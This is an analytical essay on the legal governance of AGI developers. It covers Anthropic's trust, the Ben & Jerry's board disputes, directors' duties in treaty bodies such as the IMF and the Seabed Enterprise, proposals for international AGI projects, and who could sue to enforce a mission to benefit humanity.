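The attorney general is unlikely to enforce Anthropic's trust. State officials enforce charitable trusts, but a trust that exists partly to protect shareholders' profits is not charitable. A court can appoint an enforcer when a trust has none, but Anthropic's already has two kinds of enforcer. The public therefore seems to be in a weaker position than it is with OpenAI's nonprofit, which two attorneys general supervise.

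The exact terms might improve this situation, but the trust agreement was still private when loops reviewed Anthropic's structure in early October 2026. So was a voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trustees can choose. Outsiders therefore did not know how many shares a group needed to sue, how long it had to have held them, or what a court could order if it won.

### Who can overrule the trustees

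Shareholders also have a way to change the trust without going to court. Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the shareholders or, in the early years, with the company's directors. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called this a failsafe, arguing that the trust was an experiment and that few people get such a thing right at the first attempt. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch", because investors could presumably use it to dismiss the trustees and the directors those trustees had elected. They doubt that investors would do so when humanity was truly in danger, if only because they would fear public anger or government intervention. They think the provision mainly deters the trustees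 from behaving unreasonably.

Trustees may also decide not to insist on a reasonable but costly delay if they expect investors to remove them for it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised Anthropic for never showing that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. Outsiders could not check this without knowing what percentage of shareholder support was required to override the trust.

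The public offering seems to have changed who can use the failsafe. The seven co-founders' special share now outvotes all other shares on general matters, and employees received Class E shares that vote on only a few subjects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, they would be a greater threat to the trustees than outside investors.

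Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, which were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their selfish motive for wanting a high share price, but a high price would still give them more to donate. A founder who plans to spend $16 billion on fighting disease might sincerely regret a delay that halved that sum.

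The balance could later shift towards the trust. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date. Until then, if the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of public shareholders.

### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

The directors who guarded the social mission of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had more protection than Anthropic's trustees have, and they served for much longer. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave that mission to an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could request the removal of one of them. Unilever appointed the other two, including the chief executive, and controlled the finances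 and operations.

Fried and Reiter use the companies' agreements and court filings to reconstruct what followed. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The two sides mostly kept their disagreements private for two decades. According to the independent directors, their objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law did not let the licensee, Avi Zinger, refuse to sell in particular places, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel. The chief executive appointed by Unilever added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the independent board publicly disowned that promise.

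At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. The dispute probably explains only part of the fall, because Unilever also published disappointing financial results at around the same time. Zinger sued both companies. In June 2022, Unilever settled by giving him the Israeli business permanently, with the rights to use the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic.

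Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Before the dispute, Zinger had a licence that could expire, but now he can sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he likes.

This judgement is mostly fair, but the directors did gain something. Zinger did not receive the English trademarks, and Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying Palestinian almonds or supporting the farmers who grow them. A director who cared more about Palestinians' welfare than about where the ice cream was sold might count that spending as a partial success.

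Whether the directors went beyond their mission is also less clear than Fried and Reiter suggest. Fried and Reiter note that the company's historical priorities included sustainable farming and charity, and that its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the same passage commits the company to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities". Directors could sincerely disagree about whether that covered the West Bank. A mission to benefit all of humanity would leave directors even more room to disagree.

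### Who went to court for the ice cream maker's mission

In July 2022 the independent directors sued Unilever in the name of Ben & Jerry's over the transfer to Zinger, although Unilever's two appointees voted against suing. Their claim was based on the agreements from 2000, in which Unilever had given the board primary responsibility for the mission and the brand, and had accepted that Ben & Jerry's could ask a court to stop a breach. Customers, farmers and Palestinians had no such agreement with Unilever and took no part in the lawsuit.

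The directors asked for an immediate order to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused in August 2022 because they had not shown that the transfer would cause irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, so the case ended without a final ruling on how far the board's powers went.

The board and Unilever were soon disputing the settlement. Unilever had promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator upheld its refusal in March 2024. The board sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and censored its social media posts. Unilever denied the claims.

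In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which forced out Mittal and two colleagues. The others resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge these changes, and the lawsuit was still under way when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May.

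The contract had let a plaintiff with money, inside knowledge and no stake in profits sue to protect the mission. But the right to sue belonged to Ben & Jerry's, so whoever controlled its board could decide whether to use it. If Magnum's changes were lawful, new directors could drop the case. Debra Turner's lawsuit against her late partner's foundation was less exposed to this risk, because California law let her continue it after her colleagues had removed her.

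### Whether guardians yield or go too far

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to give in. The Harvard note takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that public companies tend to lose their social commitments even when their shareholders care about them. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price and plans to close the safety team. A woman with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to keep the team, but the chance that her shares decide the outcome is one in 10,000, so refusing is worth only 50 cents to her. She therefore sells, as do the other shareholders. Boards that foresee this may close the team themselves to keep the bidder away.

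At Anthropic, the founders' votes and the trust's share make a hostile takeover almost impossible. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure on AI companies comes mainly from employees who own shares and from the large technology companies that supply computing power. Both groups can influence a board even if they own few shares, because the company cannot train models without engineers and chips.

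Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter quote, similarly predicted in 2023 that because OpenAI needed huge investments, even creative governance "will struggle to tame the profit motive". Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had on hand. If its trustees seriously worried investors, Anthropic could find it much harder to raise the rest of the money.

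Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that guardians may do too much, and what happened at Ben & Jerry's fits it. Guardians that investors cannot remove may misjudge their power, pursue a favourite cause, or care more about taking a stand than about what it achieves.

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit, namely Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to show how often guardians fail, and two of them support both the theory that guardians overreach and the theory of amoral drift. The directors of Ben & Jerry's overreached in 2021, but by 2026 the company's owner had removed them all from the board, as the theory of amoral drift predicts. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, it either did too much, by risking the whole company, or had too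 little power to make its decision last. Both theories can be true of the same case, because guardians who start a fight and lose it may leave the mission weaker than before.

Anthropic has had no comparable crisis. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 report that it had relaxed a promise to pause work on dangerous models, and would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. The change looks like drift from its mission, but loyal trustees might have supported it if they believed that falling behind careless rivals would make the world less safe. That same month, Anthropic resisted the Defense Department's demands at some commercial risk, though its leaders may have done so without pressure from the trust.

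The public record also makes guardians look worse than they are, because boardroom fights lead to lawsuits and headlines, while a quiet conversation that keeps a factory open or delays a risky product may leave no trace. Ben & Jerry's directors had such conversations for about twenty years before their most famous failure.

### The case for independent trustees

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts with people who bear a company's risks but have no dealings with it. Someone whom an AI-assisted attack might kill has no contract to negotiate, unlike customers and workers, who can bargain for better terms. Anthropic argued that a public benefit corporation's directors are allowed to consider outsiders but have little incentive to do so. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares as well. Trustees who own no shares change at least one of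 the incentives that favor shareholders, because they decide whether most of the directors keep their seats.

The trust is meant for rare decisions. Anthropic did not expect it to interfere in ordinary business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually go together. It gave the example of the trust making sure the company's leaders test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed above everything else.

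Experience in other industries is mildly encouraging. A charitable trust controls The Hershey Company, and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. The Harvard note reports that research has generally found such companies fairly profitable and less driven by short-term gains. Fried and Reiter object that these examples have little bearing on AI, because Hershey's trust needs profits to run its school and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs them to pay for research. Neither owner has to choose between its mission and its dividends, as an AI company's guardians might.

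The research also suggests that foundations do best when their directors think of themselves almost as owners, which is harder with one-year terms and frequent departures. But a trustee who served for twenty years might become as hard to challenge as the directors of Ben & Jerry's.

The scale of the possible harm is a better reason to accept guardians who sometimes go too far. An AGI developer's decisions could threaten millions of lives, whereas Unilever's investors could only lose money over ice cream. Suppose Anthropic's trustees have a 50% chance of causing a needless delay that costs $150 billion, but also reduce the risk of a $100 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. The expected cost would be $75 billion and the expected benefit $500 billion, so the trustees would be well worth having.

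If a rival took the same risk anyway nine times out of ten, the benefit would fall to $50 billion and the trustees would do more harm than good. Fried and Reiter warn more generally that companies without guardians will rush to take whatever the guarded ones give up. They also expect few companies to appoint strong guardians voluntarily after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, so they advise regulators not to rely on companies to do so.

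## Whether directors can owe a duty to a group of states

Governments that don't trust private guardians could found an AGI developer themselves and appoint its directors. If they set it up as an ordinary company, the directors would owe loyalty to the company, not to the governments that appointed them. A treaty could give the directors a duty to the member states as a group. But the best-known treaty bodies shield their directors from lawsuits and let them represent their own governments.

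Suppose ten states each invest $10 billion in a developer, receive a tenth of the shares and appoint one director. One state appoints Ana, and its government wants the developer to release a cybersecurity model immediately. The release would earn the developer $5 billion and software firms in Ana's country another $30 billion. But criminals would use the model to break into older computer systems in the other nine countries, which would cost each country an expected $10 billion.

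### Ana's duty in an ordinary company

Ana is a nominee director, meaning one whom a particular shareholder, creditor or state has appointed. In *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009), the English Court of Appeal held that nomination alone does not give a director any duty to her nominator. If Ana is also a civil servant, that job gives her duties to her government, but they cannot reduce her duties to the company. She may take her government's wishes into account as long as she honestly believes that her vote is best for the company.

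Nominee directors who put their nominator's interests ahead of the company's can cost the nominator money. In *Scottish Co-operative v Meyer* (1958), a cooperative society had set up a company with two businessmen to make rayon cloth, and its nominees held three of the five board seats. When the society no longer needed the businessmen, it withheld yarn from the company, and its nominees did nothing to protect it. The House of Lords ordered the society to buy the two men's shares at a fair price. Lord Denning wrote that the nominees were in "an impossible position" once the interests of the society and the company conflicted.

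*Kuwait Asia Bank v National Mutual Life Nominees* (1990) concerned two bank employees who sat on the board of a New Zealand finance company that later collapsed. The Privy Council in London held that, as directors, they had to ignore the bank's wishes. For the same reason, the bank was not liable for their carelessness merely because it employed and nominated them. Ana therefore could not excuse a disloyal vote by showing that her minister had instructed it, but if she was careless, her government would not automatically be liable to the other nine states. Delaware's Supreme Court took a similar view of divided loyalties in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), holding that there is "no dilution" of a director's duty when she sits on more than one board.

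These rules protect the nine states less than they seem to. Ana must put the company first, and the release would earn it $5 billion. If she honestly thinks that lawsuits and lost customers will not cancel out the profit, she can vote for the release even though it would cost the other shareholders $90 billion. By contrast, the other nine directors would be putting their governments ahead of the company if they voted against the release only to protect hospitals at home. It would be safer for them to argue that nine angry governments might ban the developer's products.

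### What states gain as shareholders or by contract

The nine states hold 90% of the shares, so they could normally dismiss Ana, but a company whose founders each appoint a director would probably protect her seat in its articles. They could bring a derivative suit if she harmed the company. In England they could also ask a court for help if the way the company was run unfairly harmed them as shareholders. But their worst losses would be in hospitals and power stations, not in the value of their shares. Under Laster's reasoning in the Meta case, directors owe shareholders no duty to prevent such losses.

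A contract would protect the member states better than a fiduciary duty would. The founders could agree at the start that the developer will not release a model without the approval of eight states, and a court could then stop a release that lacked it. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a corporation to promise its shareholders vetoes of this kind.

Founders can also change the goals that directors must pursue. Under section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors of a company with purposes other than benefiting its shareholders must pursue those purposes. If the articles committed the developer to the security of all ten states, Ana would have a legal reason to vote against her own government. She would still owe the duty to the company, but it would require almost the same things as a duty to a group of states.

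Urenco, a uranium enrichment business, is set up as an ordinary company alongside a treaty between states. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German energy companies own the rest. Under the 1970 treaty, a committee of British, Dutch and German officials must agree unanimously on sensitive matters such as the transfer of enrichment technology. Each government can openly pursue its own interests on that committee, so it does not have to ask Urenco's directors to put those interests ahead of the company's.

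### Staff and directors at the IMF and the World Bank

A treaty can also create the developer and set its rules of loyalty, as governments did in 1944 for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Article XII, section 4(c) of the IMF's Articles of Agreement requires the managing director and staff to owe their duty "entirely to the Fund and to no other authority". Article V, section 5(c) of the World Bank's articles applies almost the same rule to its president, officers and staff. An engineer with this duty at the ten states' developer would have to ignore instructions from her home government.

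The executive directors, who approve loans and decide policy, have a more ambiguous position. The World Bank gives them a "dual function" as officials of the Bank and as representatives of the countries that chose them. According to *The Executive Directors* (2006), a blog post about the Bank's board, a director owes a duty to both the Bank and those countries and should not act "simply as an ambassador". This standard requires a director to use her own judgement but doesn't specify what she should do when the Bank's interests conflict with her government's.

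Under the IMF's *Code of Conduct for the Members of the Executive Board* (2000), directors should carry out the Fund's mandate to the best of their ability and judgement. They may also pass confidential information to the governments that elected them, subject to the Fund's policies. The code's conflict-of-interest rules concern personal interests, such as a director's investments or future job. A director whose government's wishes conflict with the Fund's needs does not have to withdraw from the vote.

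Governments have strong ways to influence the IMF's executive directors. In 2008, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported that five of the 24 directors served at the discretion of the governments that appointed them, while the rest had renewable two-year terms. Members now elect all 24, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors & Management Team*, but the largest countries each elect a director alone. A provision of American law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also requires the Treasury Secretary to instruct the US director to present proposals on IMF salaries.

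On a board like the IMF's, Ana could argue openly for the release her government wanted. If the treaty required the developer to serve all ten states, voting for a release that cost nine of them $90 billion would look like a breach of its mandate, but she would face few consequences. The strongest sanction under the IMF's code is a warning, which the board can also send to the director's home government, but Ana's government wanted the release. The nine states could not sue her either, because Article IX, section 8 of the Fund's articles protects executive directors from legal process for their official acts unless the Fund waives the immunity, according to a policy statement from the IMF's legal department.

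### A mining company for mankind

The closest precedent for a developer that serves humanity is the Enterprise, the mining arm of the International Seabed Authority. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it to mine the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, but it has never done so. Under Article 137(2), in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, all rights in the seabed's minerals belong to "mankind as a whole", and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Article 140 requires mining to benefit mankind, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries.

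The Enterprise's directors would have much more independence than the IMF's. Article 5 of the United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise* creates a board of 15 people, elected by an assembly of all the member states, who serve "in their personal capacity". They may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and governments may not try to influence them. A director with a conflict of interest may not vote. If the ten states copied this article, Ana's government would break the treaty by telling her how to vote.

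However, these directors would not have to decide what is good for mankind. Under Article 12(7) of the statute, "only commercial considerations" are relevant to the Enterprise's decisions. It would pass its profits, apart from reserves, to the Authority, and the member states would decide how to share them. The convention also makes a council of 36 states responsible for safety. According to Article 162(2) in the United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority*, the council gives the Enterprise directives, and it can close areas to mining or issue emergency orders to prevent serious environmental harm.

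This division of labour avoids much of the difficulty of ranking eight billion people's interests, since the directors have a narrow task and states make the political choices. It would suit an AGI developer less well, because its directors affect everyone's safety each time they decide how to train or test a model, whereas a mining company can dig first and leave others to share out the money. The council would have to approve those training and testing decisions as well, and would need enough technical staff to understand them.

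The council also has something close to a duty to a group of states. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which reproduces a later treaty that revised these rules, requires it to "seek to promote the interests of all the members". The duty binds the council as a body of states, not individual directors, and the voting rules protect particular members more than the duty does. When the council cannot reach consensus, most important decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority within certain groups of states can still block them. Three of those groups, including the largest mineral consumers and the largest investors in seabed mining, have four seats each, so three states can be enough to block a decision.

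A mining plan that the council's technical commission has recommended, however, goes ahead unless two-thirds of the voting members, including a majority in every group, oppose it. It also normally passes if the council does not decide within 60 days. Founders of an AGI developer should be wary of copying this rule, because a divided council would then approve a dangerous release by doing nothing.

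### Why the Enterprise has never operated

The 1994 agreement kept the Enterprise inside the Authority's secretariat and ended member states' obligation to pay for its first mine. The International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026) lists the Enterprise's entire staff as an interim director general and one research assistant. The Enterprise can become independent only after somebody applies to run a joint venture with it, or after the council approves another organisation's plan to start mining. A joint venture must also meet "sound commercial principles", which neither treaty defines. So nobody knows whether governments would interfere with its directors.

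Potential partners have hesitated partly because the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, which it postponed again in July 2026. Companies can also seek permits from the United States, which never joined the convention and relies on its own 1980 law. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the mining company TMC has applied for American permits covering many of the same areas as its contracts with the Authority. According to the Authority, applications made outside the convention overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres set aside for the Enterprise.

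An AGI treaty would face the same problem, probably in a worse form. A state that stayed outside could let its companies train any models they liked, and training, unlike seabed mining, does not depend on access to a particular place.

### Which disputes a court would hear

Member states can sue a treaty body only if the treaty provides a court to hear the case. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, hears lawsuits only between states, so the nine member states could not sue the developer there. Under Article XXIX of the IMF's articles, the executive directors settle disagreements about what the articles mean, and their decisions can be appealed to the governors whom members appoint. Under a similar rule, Ana would help decide whether the treaty allowed the release she had voted for.

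The seabed treaty is better in this respect because it created a special chamber of judges. Article 187, in IMOA's *Section 5. Settlement of Disputes and Advisory Opinions*, lets a member state accuse the Authority of breaking the treaty or misusing its power. The Enterprise and mining contractors can also bring disputes over contracts. In June 2026, two TMC subsidiaries brought a case before the tribunal, arguing that the Authority had treated them unfairly when investigating their compliance with their contracts.

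*Contentious Proceedings before the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, a guide from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), lists who may use the tribunal's chamber: member states, the International Seabed Authority, the Enterprise, and state-owned or state-sponsored miners. "Mankind" owns the minerals but is not on the list, so if a mining project ruined a fisherman's catch, he would need a state to take up his case.

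Article 189 also bars the judges from replacing the Authority's judgement with their own. If the ten states adopted these rules, the nine could argue that the developer had misused its power to enrich one member, but they could not ask the judges to decide whether the model was safe enough. Article 187 does not provide for claims against individual directors either. The Enterprise's statute allows lawsuits in the national courts of member states where it has an office or does business, so the Enterprise would be easier to sue than the IMF.

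### Villagers in Gujarat and a coal-fired power station

People outside the treaty usually have to sue in a national court, where the organisation will claim immunity. In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Fishermen and farmers later sued the IFC in Washington, alleging that the plant had polluted their air and water and that the IFC had failed to enforce the loan's environmental conditions.

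The US Supreme Court removed the plaintiffs' first obstacle in *Jam v. IFC* (2019). A 1945 US statute gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments were almost completely immune when Congress passed it, but they have since lost their immunity for many commercial activities. The justices held, by seven votes to one, that international organisations' immunity is now limited in the same way.

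The villagers still never got a trial. The district court dismissed the case because the claims were based mainly on what had happened at the plant in India, not on commercial activity in the United States. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. People harmed by the ten states' developer might do better if it had its headquarters and servers in Washington, because it would have both decided to release the model and released it there.

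But the founders could prevent such a lawsuit by writing wider immunity into the developer's treaty, which the Supreme Court noted is possible and the IMF's treaty does. Some protection is reasonable, since without it the host country's courts could control a project that belongs to ten states. Full immunity, though, would leave a hospital that lost patients in an attack with no claim against the developer, however careless its directors had been.

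### An inspection panel for people without a court

The World Bank created another route in 1993, after protests over its support for a dam on India's Narmada river. Two or more people in a borrowing country can complain to its Inspection Panel that the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies. They do not have to prove that the Bank broke the law or find a government to support them. The Panel's three independent members examine the complaint and can recommend an investigation. Members can never work for the Bank after their term, a rule meant to discourage them from trying to please it.

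The panel cannot award compensation or stop a project. It can investigate only if the executive directors, who approved the loan, agree to have their own decision examined. They also decide what to do about its findings.

A panel at the ten states' developer could review safety records that no outside plaintiff would see, possibly before a release. Its founders would have to drop the requirement that complainants live in a borrowing country, because a cyberattack can cause harm anywhere. They would also have to bar Ana and her colleagues from voting on whether the panel may investigate them.

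### When the nine can sue Ana's government

The nine states might have a stronger case against the tenth state than against the developer or Ana. Normally a state sues over an injury to itself, but some treaties create obligations that each member owes to all the others. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ, accusing it of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia, in West Africa, had suffered no special harm. The court rejected the objection in 2022, by fifteen votes to one. Every member of the Genocide Convention has an interest in preventing genocide, so any member can sue another for breaking it.

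An AGI treaty could create a common obligation, such as never using the developer to put another country's population at serious risk. Any member could then sue on behalf of the common interest, even if its own population was safe. The treaty would also need to secure every member's consent to the court's jurisdiction, because an obligation's importance does not by itself give judges the power to hear a case. The Gambia had that consent because the Genocide Convention sends disputes to the ICJ.

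Ana's government might answer that the developer's board made the decision. Greece tried a similar defence after it opposed Macedonia's bid to join NATO in 2008. It had promised in a 1995 agreement not to object if Macedonia applied under a provisional name, but it argued that NATO's members had taken the decision together. In 2011 the ICJ held that it could judge Greece's conduct without judging NATO's, and found that Greece had broken its promise. The court granted only a declaration of the breach, which did not get Macedonia into NATO.

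Directors cannot be sued in cases like these, because only states can appear before the ICJ and the obligation belongs to Ana's government, not to her. The court could order that government to stop pressing for the release, but it could not remove Ana, make her pay or rule that she had been disloyal. If the treaty also barred governments from instructing directors, as the Enterprise's statute does, her government could argue that her vote was her own.

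### Plans for a joint AGI project

No group of states has yet founded an AGI developer like the one in the example, but researchers have proposed several. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the best model is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Member countries invested in it and received votes in proportion to their shares. Forethought prefers it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, because companies will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Such a body can also change, as Intelsat did in 2001 when its members handed its satellites to a private company.

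Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for a project to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity". The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and other countries could join later. Representatives of countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on a board of governors. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

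The draft specifies votes in detail but gives the governors no duties. It doesn't settle whether a governor should follow her government's instructions or what she should do if they conflict with humanity's benefit, and it names no court. Calling the governors "representatives" suggests they would mostly speak for their governments. The project would also hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to build the AI. Their directors would keep their existing duties under Delaware law, so the people closest to the work might owe the member states only what the contract required.

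Member states would therefore have to rely mostly on the voting rules for protection. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes, which the nine founders together would barely reach, since the other eight would share 15%. But if later members bought no voting shares and the project counted only the founders' votes, the American share would rise to 78%, and the United States could approve a deployment alone. Forethought's main text prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but its draft treaty omits that condition.

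Forethought also proposes physical controls. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. In the example, such a system might protect the nine states better than any duty of Ana's, because her government could not release the model without them. But a single government could misuse the switches by threatening to stop everyone's work unless it got its way.

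Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it and enforce a ban on everyone else. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, a forum post about the plan, compares MAGIC to CERN. In their summary of the plan, Hausenloy and colleagues promise to share the benefits equitably among the signatories, but define no duty for the people who would run the institution. This omission is more serious because the institution would be a monopoly, so people who distrusted its directors could not turn to a competitor.

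CERN separates loyalties much as the IMF does. National delegates govern it, while its director-general and staff may not take instructions from governments. But CERN's founding treaty requires it to make its results generally available, which an AGI developer could not safely do with every model.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) takes CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that fear depending on the two dominant AI nations. The partnership would help its members preserve their sovereignty and gain influence over how the world governs AI. Those are interests of the member states, and a director who served them faithfully would not necessarily be serving anyone else. Her duties would also depend on which precedent the partnership followed, because Airbus is a company with shareholders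 and CERN is a treaty body.

### When ten governments agree and humanity loses

So far the tenth state's interests have conflicted with those of the other nine, but all ten could agree on a release that would earn them $200 billion and would cost the rest of the world $500 billion. Directors with a duty to the member states should approve it, and no member would have a reason to sue. A duty to humanity would forbid it, as would Benvenisti's view that governments should spare foreigners needless harm.

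A director might serve humanity by defying the other members. Suppose Ana's government wants to give away a medical model that would save 2 million lives in poor countries but cost drug companies in the other nine states $90 billion. She would have a strong reason to oppose the release if she owed a duty to the group, and to support it if she owed one to humanity. The harm to the other nine matters under both duties, but a duty to humanity would require her to weigh it against everyone else's gains.

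Governments' interests can also differ from those of their citizens. All ten governments might welcome a model that could identify their critics from a few lines of anonymous writing. They may also care too little about people who will live after the next election, let alone after the next century.

As with state attorneys general, the conflict is smallest over extinction and probably largest over money and power. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. Forethought calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from controlling AGI alone. Its plan reserves 10% of the equity for all countries that follow the rules, split half equally between countries and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about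 1% of the total equity, and the United States 52%.

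## Ways to give the mission someone who can sue

A certificate, trust or treaty can commit directors to benefiting humanity and still leave nobody with both the right and a reason to sue them. A hypothetical breach shows how much depends on the legal form.

An AGI developer's head of safety warns the board in a memo that a new model gives usable help with making a dangerous virus, and asks for two more months of testing. The directors read the memo and discuss it for an hour. They release the model the next day anyway, because a rival is about to launch and a delay would cost $4 billion in sales. The minutes record all of this, and no director has a conflict of interest.

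| Legal form | Who can sue | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | A shareholder, on the company's behalf | Bad faith, disloyalty or deliberate lawbreaking | A halt to the release, or damages paid to the company |
| Delaware PBC | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million if the company is listed | That the directors failed to balance the three interests and fall outside the safe harbor | A halt; damages only in rare cases |
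| Model-law benefit corporation | The company, a director, large shareholders and anyone the articles name | That the directors ignored an interest they had to consider, or failed to pursue the public benefit | A halt or a fresh decision, but no damages |
| Charity | The attorney general, a relator and, in California, a fellow director | That the directors put revenue above the charity's purpose | A halt, removal of directors, or damages paid to the charity |
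| OpenAI | The Foundation and probably other shareholders; California's attorney general can enforce his agreement with the Foundation | That the Group's directors counted money in a safety decision | A halt, possibly damages, or an order that the Foundation use its powers |
| Anthropic | Shareholders with $2 million of shares can sue the directors; the company and some shareholders can sue the trustees | The same as at any Delaware PBC; against trustees, that they neglected the trust's purpose | A halt; orders against trustees depend partly on a private agreement |
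| Treaty body | A member state, if the treaty provides a court | That the body broke the treaty or misused its powers | Usually a ruling against the body, not its directors |

The table leaves out lawsuits over injuries and consumer protection, which do not depend on anyone's loyalty to a mission.

The minutes would help the directors of a Delaware PBC, because they show that the board knew about the danger and weighed it against the money. At OpenAI Group, the same minutes would be close to an admission that the directors broke the mission-only clause. But the risk of being killed by the virus would not by itself let a person sue in any of the seven cases.

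Founders or legislators could add a plaintiff in at least four ways.

| Design | Who appoints the enforcer | Who pays | What the enforcer can see | Who can remove the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside plaintiff named in the articles | The founders | The plaintiff, unless the articles provide money | Whatever the articles promise | Shareholders, by amending the articles |
| Outsider with a contract | The people who sign the contract | Whoever the contract says | Whatever the contract promises | Nobody acting alone, if changes need the outsider's consent |
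| British regulator | A government minister | The regulator, mostly from company fees | Company records, through an investigation | The government, but not the company |
| French verifier | Normally the company | Normally the company | All documents relevant to the mission | The company, by choosing someone else when the term ends |

### A plaintiff named in the articles

A developer formed under the model benefit corporation law could use its articles or bylaws to name an outside plaintiff, such as a university's biosecurity institute. The articles would be safer, because boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders.

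Some states that borrowed the model law dropped this option. *Strange Creatures* (Lacovara, 2011) notes that Maryland's statute and New York's bill both left out the model's rules on who may sue. Delaware does not offer this option either.

Even where the option exists, the institute might lose. It would have to show that the directors ignored the public's interests or failed to pursue the public benefit, and they could respond that they spent an hour on the memo. The institute would also need to learn about the memo before the release, and the model law gives it no right to see it. Adding a new plaintiff helps little unless the articles also give directors a more definite duty and require them to share information.

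### A contract that an outsider can enforce

Contracts can be much more definite. *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (Alexander, 2016) draws on Colin Mayer's point that outsiders can rely on an ordinary company's promise only if they have a contractual right to it or if keeping it continues to make money for shareholders. A promise to delay a profitable model stops making money for shareholders once the company has to act on it, so outsiders need a contract.

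The simplest method is a contract between the developer and the biosecurity institute. The developer could also make the promise to someone else, such as an investor or a government, for the institute's benefit. American law lets a third party enforce such a promise if the contract was meant to give them that right, but not if they would only benefit incidentally.

Courts are reluctant to find that a promise benefiting the public was intended to let members of the public enforce it. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies had promised the US government that they would train and hire unemployed people in East Los Angeles. Residents sued when the jobs did not appear, and the California Supreme Court held that they had no right to enforce the promise. By the same reasoning, a contract that promised to "benefit humanity" would probably give nobody outside it a claim unless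 it said who may sue.

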